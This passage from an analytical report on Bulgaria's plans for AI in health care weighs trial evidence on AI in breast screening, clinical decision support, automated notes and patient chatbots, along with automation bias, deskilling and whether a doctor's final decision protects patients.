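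Kluge's figures show how many countries lack rules, but not how many patients have been harmed as a result. Rules take time to write, and patients could meanwhile miss out on tools as useful as the one in Coimbra. Kluge asked for governance to "keep pace" with use, not for a halt, which would allow some tools to be introduced while the rules are still being developed.

### Bulgarian doctors, patients and the ombudsman

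The ministry made public consensus a condition for going ahead, but there is little sign of public debate about the draft. Neither the Bulgarian Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, nor any patient organisation appears to have published a reply. It is unclear whether nurses' organisations or the data protection authority have taken a position, though both would have reason to, given the shortage of nurses and the amount of patient data the plans would require.

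The medical association's silence on the vision does not mean that it approves. It has spoken out on other health policies. In August 2026, responding to a series of bills on control, spending and corruption, it said this was no time for "experiments" at the expense of Bulgarian health care. It called for an expert debate with public institutions, parliamentary parties and everyone else concerned, Duma reported. The association might well want a similar debate about the vision, but the statement is not evidence of its views on AI.

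Some doctors have discussed medical AI in general. The Bulgarian radiologists' association made it a main theme of a joint congress with Balkan colleagues in October 2026, according to Zdrave.net. In September, the site reported that doctors on the television channel bTV saw AI as a second pair of eyes for doctors, though not yet able to act as a patient's doctor. One of them, the oncologist Lyubov Simeonova, said that almost every patient looks up symptoms online before an appointment, according to the site. Later that month, in a Zdrave.net article for World Heart Day, a Professor Dimitrov described AI as an analytical tool that can support decisions throughout a patient's care. These views are close to the ministry's position that AI should add to doctors' skills.

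A sharper dispute concerns disability assessments. Regional and national medical boards, known as TELK and NELK, rule on disability. A bill to amend the Health Act would let an automated system decide which of their rulings are "risky" and trigger a review. On 10 November 2026 the ombudsman, Velislava Delcheva, proposed deleting this provision, according to Zdrave.net. The state does have a fraud problem, and later that month Duma reported 11 detentions in an operation against false disability rulings.

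The ombudsman was responding only to the bill, but the case is also relevant to the vision. The system would choose whose rulings to reopen, and people would presumably still carry out the reviews and make the final decisions. Having a ruling reopened could itself cause months of worry for someone who depends on a disability pension. The ministry's promise that professionals will have the last word does not cover that initial choice.

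### What doctors, students and the public think

None of the available surveys asked Bulgarians about the vision, and few asked doctors about AI at all. *Perceived Trust in Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* (Radeva, Hristova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 156 Bulgarian eye specialists and trainees. The survey is undated, but the paper was submitted in August 2025. Only 7.5% of respondents fully trusted AI to make a diagnosis and 5.7% trusted its treatment advice, while 58% expected it to have a positive effect on their field.

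The trust figures are hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that the answer options ran from "I don't trust it at all" to "I cannot estimate", with no option such as "I fully trust it", so it is unclear which answer the 7.5% chose. The survey also did not ask whether the doctors had ever used AI at work. Its other results may be more useful. Trainees were more willing than specialists to follow AI recommendations, which fits the ministry's worry that young doctors will rely on them too much. Respondents also named a lack of regulation and training as obstacles, as Kluge does.

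A dental survey distinguished more clearly between AI as help and AI as a replacement. In *Attitudes of dentists and patients towards the introduction of artificial intelligence*, submitted in November 2024, Kostov and Yordanova (2025) surveyed dentists at a national forum, fourth- and fifth-year dental students, and patients. The table gives the share of each group who said they would trust AI with each task.

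| Task | Dentists (53) | Students (192) | Patients (251) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining, reading or interpreting some of the data for a diagnosis | 41.5% | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| Making the whole diagnosis | 3.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Treating teeth with a computer-controlled machine | 13.2% | 10.9% | 13.5% |

Trust fell sharply in every group when AI took over the whole diagnosis. The dentists' figures come from a sample of only 53, so 3.8% is two dentists. Patients were undecided more often than dentists were.

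*Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Medical Students Toward Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Hristamyan, Shopov and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 732 students at the Medical University of Plovdiv, a third of them from abroad. About 70% chose the loss of the "human element" as their main ethical concern, and roughly a third felt unprepared to use AI with patients. Almost 90% said they were familiar with AI, but only 10 to 15% cited their university courses as a source of information, and social media was the most common source. The ministry's demand for AI literacy therefore addresses a real gap, at least in Plovdiv.

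Pollsters have mostly asked the general public about AI as a whole. The agency Myara telephoned 801 adults between 14 and 18 March 2025 and asked how they felt about AI's development. About 42% were worried and 18.7% enthusiastic, while 37% said they were unfamiliar with the subject, according to BTA's *Myara Agency Poll* (2025). Alpha Research interviewed 1,000 adults face to face about generative AI between 7 and 14 July 2025. Of these, 36% expected it to benefit humanity through advances in fields such as science and medicine, and 32% saw a threat, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Bulgarian users divided over AI* (2025). Neither poll shows whether people would accept AI in their own treatment.

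The drug maker STADA asked about treatment in an online survey of 20 countries, including Bulgaria, in February and March 2026. Half of respondents were open to AI managing their appointments, but 41% would never trust its diagnosis as much as a doctor's, according to STADA's *AI Is Transforming Healthcare* (2026). Only 11% would have no reservations about consulting AI instead of a doctor. These results combine all 20 countries, so Bulgarian opinion could differ. STADA separately reports that only 20% of Bulgarians were satisfied with the preventive care on offer, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

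Bulgarians may listen to their doctors about AI more readily than to the Health Ministry. BTA reported that 21% of respondents in the Trend poll had no trust at all in the ministry, compared with 3% who had none in general practitioners and specialists.

### Where the positions part

The ministry, Vigenin, Nenov and Kluge all want AI to support doctors. They differ, at least in emphasis, on five questions:

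1. Does AI improve diagnosis, treatment and hospital work enough to justify introducing it widely? Nenov expects quick gains from simple tasks, while the ministry wants a pilot and clear evidence first.
2. Does a doctor's final decision protect patients well enough? Nenov would allow agents more freedom where he considers the risk low. Kluge doubts that staff can correct a system they have learned to trust and cannot question.
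3. Must patients consent before others use their data? Vigenin wants researchers to have better access, with guarantees of privacy. Nenov lists consent among the conditions for trust.
4. What does the law require, and who answers for harm? Vigenin and Nenov leave responsibility for clinical decisions with the doctor, and Kluge wants countries to set liability standards for when an AI system fails.
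5. Can Bulgaria carry the plans out? Nenov believes that the digital foundations already exist. Vigenin wants money in the national budget, and Kluge wants a strategy and trained staff.

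## Whether AI improves diagnosis, treatment and hospital work

The Health Ministry's claim that experience abroad "clearly" shows a return on investment in all clinical and administrative processes is too broad. In breast screening, good trials show that AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work. The results for decision support and chatbots are much weaker, and even in breast screening it is uncertain whether AI saves money.

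Randomised trials provide the most reliable evidence because their groups are alike at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool.

An AI tool can make diagnosis more accurate, save staff time, improve patients' health or lower costs, and it may do one of these without the others. Finding more tumours does not help patients if the extra tumours were harmless. Saving an hour in radiology reduces costs only if the hospital pays for fewer hours or uses the hour for work it would otherwise have paid for.

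### Breast screening

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit from medical AI in breast screening and colonoscopy. The main breast screening trial is Sweden's MASAI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram separately, as European guidelines recommend. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious spots. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

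The table shows the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and the detection rates given in a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

| MASAI result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
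| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear result, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had 44% fewer scans to read.

The last row, on interval cancers, is the closest the trial came to measuring patients' health. These cancers appear between one screening and the next and tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and they did.

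With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared over the next two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many belong to each group. The MASAI trial measured screening accuracy and does not show whether fewer women died.

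Studies in other countries found similar results. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women for further tests. In Denmark's screening programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

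A South Korean study may be more relevant to hospitals with few radiologists, because only one radiologist read each scan. Detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 with AI, and recalls did not change significantly. If Bulgarian centres use one reader, they should not expect to save 44% of the work, because they have no second reading to cut.

AI can also create work. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial among women who had clear mammograms but whom AI rated as high risk. Those who had an extra MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. A hospital would need spare MRI scanners and staff to offer these extra scans.

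The United Kingdom is one of the eight countries on the ministry's list. In November 2026, nine months after the vision appeared, England launched a trial with nearly 700,000 women to assess whether AI can improve early detection of breast cancer. The trial will cost £10 million and take three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Its size suggests that the benefit is not yet clear. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the trial but warned that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

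### Whether AI screening saves money

Sweden is also on the ministry's list. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) modelled the costs there for 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74. With AI, radiologists did 11,810 fewer readings, which saved €20,703, but the software licence cost €20,840, so the hospital saved nothing on reading.

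The overall saving in the model was still €59,320, because finding cancers earlier made treatment cheaper. This figure is probably too high. The researchers did not have MASAI's final results and assumed that every extra cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer. This assumption roughly halved interval cancers in the model, but in MASAI they fell by only 12%, and even that may have been chance.

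Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, modelled British screening and found that the result depends on whether AI replaces anyone:

- Replacing one of the two readers with AI saved £31 per woman over her lifetime.
- Keeping both readers and adding AI cost £73 more.
- Using AI alone saved £160, though its effect on health could have been a small gain or a small loss.

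Bulgaria could not use AI alone, even where that is cheapest, because the vision promises that health professionals will keep the final decision. AI alone is also not always cheaper. In a model of breast cancer screening in Singapore, it missed 85 cancers, compared with 144 for double reading, but it raised 4,097 false alarms and increased total costs, according to *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*.

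The Swedish and British models' estimates of the health benefit differ widely. AI gave each woman the equivalent of about four extra days in full health in the Swedish model, but less than two hours in the British one, where it replaced a reader. The countries screen different age groups at different intervals, but a gap this large suggests that the estimates depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions.

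Staff pay is one assumption that Bulgaria should check. Each reading cost £25.11 in the British model and only €2.70 in the Swedish one. The Swedish hospital used a second reader for 30% of scans instead of all of them, which saved 70% of €2.70, or about €1.90 per woman, the same amount as the licence cost. If a Bulgarian radiologist's time cost half as much as a Swedish one's and the licence price did not change, reading with AI would cost almost €1 more per woman than reading without it. Bulgaria might still consider the software worth the extra cost because it finds more cancers or because radiologists are hard to recruit.

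### Decision support with language models

The best test of a language model that advises health workers comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 9,691 patients at 16 Penda Health clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly divided 103 clinical officers, who qualify to treat patients with a three-year diploma, into two groups. Both groups used the same electronic records, but one also had a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read what the officer typed, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and showed a green, yellow or red alert.

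Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the researchers estimated slightly fewer failures with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect probably lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

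The quality of the work did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations without knowing which officers had used AI, and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. An earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among staff who used the tool.

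Better decisions did not produce healthier patients. One likely reason is that many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. Another is that staff often did not take the tool's advice. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, they followed it fully in about a fifth of cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. Staff can also accept wrong advice, which is a separate problem. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A trial could need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions.

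The trial gave some support to the ministry's claim about returns. Running the language model cost about four US cents per patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. These figures leave out the cost of building the tool, connecting it to the records and training staff. GPT-4o is well behind the models of late 2026, so a trial of a newer model might give better results. The Kenyan results do not show how well a newer model would do, so a hospital buying a newer tool should ask for a trial of that tool.

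### Automated notes

Paperwork looks like the easiest place to save time, and both the ministry and Sirma's Dejan Nenov want AI to draft documents. But better notes do not always make work faster. The Kenyan tool gave advice and did not write notes, but officers who used it wrote more complete ones. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and consultations with the tool were if anything slightly longer.

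Agweyu and colleagues also mention a small pilot trial in Japan, another country on the ministry's list, in which a language model drafted notes and health workers checked them. The notes were better than those staff wrote alone and just as accurate, but efficiency stayed about the same. This is a reason to try such software, but it does not show that a hospital would need fewer staff hours.

The time doctors spend checking AI drafts is easy to overlook. If a program drafts a discharge letter in seconds but the doctor needs six minutes to find and correct a wrong dose, the hospital saves little over a letter that takes eight minutes to write. A fair test would time the whole task, from the end of the visit to the doctor's signature, and count the mistakes left in the final letter.

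### Chatbots used by patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to use one of three language models. The others could use whatever they normally would, and most searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

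When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, which was worse than the group without the models. The groups were about equally accurate in choosing what to do, and most people in each group chose wrongly.

The conversations help explain this. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models made mistakes too. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

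A 2024 trial with doctors found a similar but milder result. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those using a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A model's exam results are therefore a poor guide to how much it will help its user.

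Bean and colleagues used models that are now old, and researchers disagree about newer ones. A team at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and overestimated that of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) reply in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test was unlike real use because the chatbot had to pick one of four answers and could not ask questions. They tested five newer models with exam-style questions and with messages written as a patient might write them, and concluded that the format had caused the failures.

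They may be right about the format, but their messages came from prepared cases. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared, partly because real people forget to mention things. A newer chatbot may be better at getting people to supply missing details, but that would have to be tested with ordinary users.

Chatbots may be more useful for preparing for a visit than for deciding whether one is necessary. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google program that resembles the intake agent Nenov proposes. The program asked about the patient's problem, explained what to expect and listed questions for the doctor. Afterwards, 74% of its users felt prepared, compared with 57% of those who used a plain chatbot built on the same model.

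The study shows that a structured conversation works better than an open one, but not that using AI is better than preparing without it, because everyone had a chatbot. The researchers worked for Google. Only 802 of the 5,960 people who joined had a conversation included in the analysis, and too few people answered the later survey to show whether their appointments went better.

Researchers know much less about what happens when patients use ordinary chatbots outside studies. *Patient use of AI chatbots* (Hutnyan, 2026) describes current knowledge as "next to nothing". The ministry is therefore right to warn people against replacing a doctor with an app. It could make its planned information campaign more useful by first testing the most popular chatbots in Bulgarian, with Bulgarian users, and then telling the public which mistakes to watch for.

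### False alarms and the shortage of specialists

The ministry's hopes for prevention depend heavily on wearable devices that detect disease early. Even an accurate device can raise many false alarms when the disease is rare.

Suppose 10,000 people wear a device that checks for a disease, and 1% of them, or 100 people, have it. The device has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Its specificity is 95%, so it correctly clears 95% of the 9,900 healthy people and raises a false alarm for the other 495. Of the 585 alarms, only 90, or about 15%, are true.

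The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two show what happens with a better device or a group at higher risk. All the figures are invented.

| 10,000 people, sensitivity 90% | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% are ill, specificity 95% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% are ill, specificity 98.5% | 90 | 10 | about 149 | 38% |
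| 10% are ill, specificity 95% | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

Everyone who gets an alarm needs an examination. Kardzhali, the district with the fewest general practitioners, has about three for every 10,000 people. Each of them would have to see roughly 190 people because of this one device, and about 160 of those people would be healthy. Those who needed a specialist would join the same queue as patients who already had symptoms, which could delay diagnosis for people who are seriously ill.

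A low share of true alarms can be acceptable. In the German study, only 17.9% of the women radiologists recalled after screening with AI had cancer. A screening programme can plan for these women and book their further tests, whereas someone alerted by a watch may go to whichever doctor is available.

The ministry could limit the problem by starting with people at high risk. In the last row of the table, the same device finds ten times as many cases and raises slightly fewer false alarms. Before it pays for the devices, the ministry should also decide who will examine people after an alarm. The same calculation applies to a sepsis alarm on a hospital ward, where most patients do not have sepsis at any given moment.

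### Why a good result abroad may not carry over

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health accepts that every product needs testing in Bulgarian conditions. Such testing matters because several factors that helped in the Swedish screening trials may be missing in Bulgaria.

In Sweden, more than 95% of women who are screened return for the next round, and Lyth and colleagues assumed in their model that all of them would. In Bulgaria, according to OECD figures, most women aged 50 to 69 had not had a recent mammogram. A campaign that reached them would bring in many women who had not had one for years, if ever. These women would probably have more undetected cancers than those who attend regularly, and radiologists would often have no earlier scan to compare with the new one.

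Transpara, the program in the Swedish cost model, scores scans from 1 to 10, and its makers set the scores so that about a tenth of scans would receive each one. The hospital in that model sends scans with scores of 8 to 10 to two radiologists. If Bulgarian women or mammography machines differ from those the makers used to set the scores, far more or far fewer than 30% of scans could score 8 or higher. Radiologists would save little time if too many did, and if too few did, a second radiologist might not see a scan that needed one.

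Language matters for decision support and notes. The Kenyan tool gave advice that followed Kenya's national guidelines. A Bulgarian version would need to follow Bulgarian guidelines and understand how local doctors write, including their abbreviations. A model that does well on English exam questions could still misread a Bulgarian doctor's hurried note.

The way staff work can matter as much as the software. Korom and colleagues stress that their good results required a tool that fitted the clinic's routine and active efforts to get staff to use it. Agweyu and colleagues think the regular audits and feedback at Penda's clinics before the trial left less room for AI to improve care, so clinics with weaker routines might gain more. But Bulgarian patients usually see fully trained doctors, who may need the advice less than clinical officers do. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

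### What a Bulgarian trial should measure

Bulgaria could not easily repeat the Swedish MASAI trial. Even with almost 106,000 women, its researchers could not show that AI reduced interval cancers. A smaller Bulgarian trial would be better used to check whether the software is as accurate on local patients and machines, and whether hospitals can act on its findings. The ministry would have to rely mainly on larger trials abroad for evidence on deaths and other rare outcomes.

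*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a related difficulty in choosing what to measure. Deaths matter most, but many things besides the AI affect them. A measure such as the number of correct diagnoses is easier to link to the tool but is weaker evidence that patients benefit. A trial should therefore include both kinds of measure, and the ministry should choose them before the results come in so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

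For breast screening, a useful set would be:

- cancers found, and how advanced they were
- women recalled, and how many of them turned out to be healthy
- cancers that appeared in the two years after a clear result
- radiologists' hours, including the time spent on follow-up tests
- the waiting time from a suspicious scan to a diagnosis
- the full cost, including the licence, computer systems and training

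Counting cancers that appear after a clear screening result requires linking screening records to later diagnoses. The NHIS already records cancer cases, so it could make this possible without each hospital having to trace its patients.

For decision support, the trial could compare doctors with and without the tool, as in Kenya, and follow patients for longer than 14 days. For automated notes, it should record total working time and errors in the signed document.

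The trial should also take place where the ministry most hopes AI will help. If only university hospitals in Sofia took part, the results would be weak evidence of how AI would perform in a municipal hospital with one radiologist and an older scanner. Researchers should report each type of hospital separately, because the average could be good even if the results in small hospitals were poor. They should also follow patients after the scan. If a small hospital found more suspicious spots but its patients then waited three months for a biopsy, the money might do more good spent on biopsies.

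## Whether a doctor's final decision is enough protection

Under the Bulgarian Ministry of Health's rule, health professionals keep the final decision and are professionally responsible for it. The ministry wants hospitals to set out who does what and when, so that this responsibility stays clear.

There are good reasons for this rule. A doctor can examine the patient, notice that the record is out of date and ask what the patient wants from treatment. Doctors and programs also tend to make different mistakes, so a doctor may catch an error that the program would repeat for every similar patient. If something goes wrong, the patient can ask a named person to account for it.

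Giving the doctor the final decision protects patients only if the doctor can recognise bad advice and reject it. For that, a doctor needs time to check, skill that does not depend on the program, an explanation worth checking and real freedom to disagree. The ministry covers skill and explanations in some detail but sets no minimum time for checking. It offers staff a way to complain but no specific protection for a doctor who overrules a program.

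### How doctors respond to wrong advice

People who work with automated systems tend to accept suggestions even when they are wrong, which researchers call automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

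The experiment shows how strongly bad advice can sway even experts, but not how often this happens in hospitals, because the researchers planted far more mistakes than a product in clinical use would make and no patient depended on the answers.

A program can also mislead a doctor by marking nothing. A team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at these scans slightly less.

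The same readers coped better with false alarms. On scans without cancer that the tool had wrongly marked, they gave the correct answer 39% of the time, up from 21% without AI. The test was small and deliberately full of AI errors, but the difference makes sense, because doctors can question a mark they see but have nothing to question when the tool fails to mark a cancer.

Less extreme tests give lower rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology images, found a rate of automation bias of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, although there may have been too few of them to tell. It did seem to make them worse, because participants in a hurry kept closer to the program's wrong answers. A hospital that buys AI to shorten appointments could therefore weaken its doctors' check on the AI's answers.

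Doctors do not always copy what a program gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot prepared real patients' cases before the patients saw a specialist. Researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but similar notes do not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong summary.

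The problem also arises with human advice. In another experiment covered by the same review as the Dratsch study, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. The pressure to agree may differ, however. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out that a doctor who overrules a program and is wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can look safer (Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025)).

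### Whether doctors lose their own skill

A doctor who relies on a tool for long enough may become worse at working without it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks adenomas, and used it on some days but not on others.

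*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the doctors began using AI with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI and 22.4% afterwards. The true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

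The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, no better than before they had the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because doctors in the comparison group already depended on it.

The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the extra work could have caused the fall. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

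A Dutch group, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offered a milder reading in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argued that when AI reliably watches for growths, doctors may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. In their view, this shift does harm only if hospitals let staff lose the skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they called for proper trials.

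A later, larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the results beside the Polish ones. The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

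| Share of colonoscopies with a growth found | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The experienced doctors may have become slightly worse, but a decline as large as the one in Poland is unlikely.

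Both studies may be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to a Bulgarian hospital, because it resembles a day when a system that staff normally use has broken down.

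Colonoscopy studies give little support to the ministry's greatest worry, which is about students and young doctors. The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI and did not get worse afterwards. In a Polish study of six doctors, those who had learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). But spotting a polyp is a narrow visual skill, so these results do not show whether a trainee who always sees a program's list of diagnoses will learn to think of one that is missing from it.

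### When AI alone does better than a doctor using it

In some tests, giving the doctor the final decision lowered the score. In the trial of written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with a language model scored 76%, while the model alone scored 92%. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a similar result for chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. An AI model outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists on a standard measure of accuracy, but the radiologists did not improve on average when they could see its answers. They gave its advice too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

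A meta-analysis of 52 studies found that AI usually helped clinicians, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than researchers expected (*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*).

The way doctors and AI work together can narrow the gap between the doctors' performance and the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and set out where they disagreed. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they consulted the program after answering and 85% when they consulted it from the start. The program alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's summary), which was not significantly better than either group using it.

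In this trial, when doctors answered first and then saw the program's assessment, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Although the researchers had instructed the program to assess the case independently first, it also seemed to lean towards the doctor's answer, which would make it less useful as a second opinion.

A doctor's review can lower accuracy. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who accepts every answer also gets 90 right. A doctor who corrects half of the 10 mistakes but wrongly overrules a tenth of the 90 correct answers gains 5 cases and loses 9, ending with 86. To improve on this program, a doctor must overrule its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of its right ones. If the program were right in 98 of 100 cases, the doctor would have to overrule wrong answers at more than 49 times the rate of right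 ones.

This arithmetic doesn't show that AI should decide alone, because it gives every mistake equal weight. If the five mistakes the doctor caught were missed heart attacks and the nine new ones led only to unnecessary blood tests, patients would be better off with the doctor. The written cases also included the history, examination and test results, which somebody in a clinic has to collect.

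The results also do not support the ministry's rule as it stands, because they show that a doctor's final word does not by itself make care safer. A low joint score for doctors and AI could be a reason to remove the doctor or to improve how the two work together, and the score alone cannot show which. Rajpurkar would have AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing AI advice only when they were unsure. The ministry's rule does not allow AI to read cases alone, even for a task where trials showed that this was safe.

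### What an explanation can show

The ministry requires extra explanation tools for opaque models. Some colour the parts of a scan that most affected the result. Others estimate how much each item, such as age or a blood test, raised or lowered a risk score. A language model can also write reasons in sentences.

Tools that explain a prediction can expose an obvious fault. If the coloured area on a chest X-ray covers the hospital's label and not the lungs, the doctor has good reason to distrust the result. But colour over the correct part of the lung does not show whether the spot there is cancer. Most of these explanations are approximations that software calculates after the prediction. A small change to the image can alter them, and two methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same result, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

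Explanations of an AI system's advice do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a language model that showed doctors its steps and its use of outside tools. Doctors were less likely to misjudge when to trust this model than a version without the tools, but the researchers still classed 49 cases (23.9%) as over-reliance on a wrong answer.

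Doctors may benefit more from a program that shows how certain it is or links each statement to a document they can open. The program could also give no advice when it is unsure. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduced the overall harm from automation bias in an experiment with clinicians, but they also missed more cases. As with the unmarked mammograms, they may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that nothing was wrong.

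How easily a doctor can check a program's answer probably matters more than how well the program explains it. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on a scan in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with many symptoms can take as much thought as making one. Requiring a doctor to make the final decision is therefore likely to protect patients better in imaging than in general diagnosis, although no trial has tested this directly.

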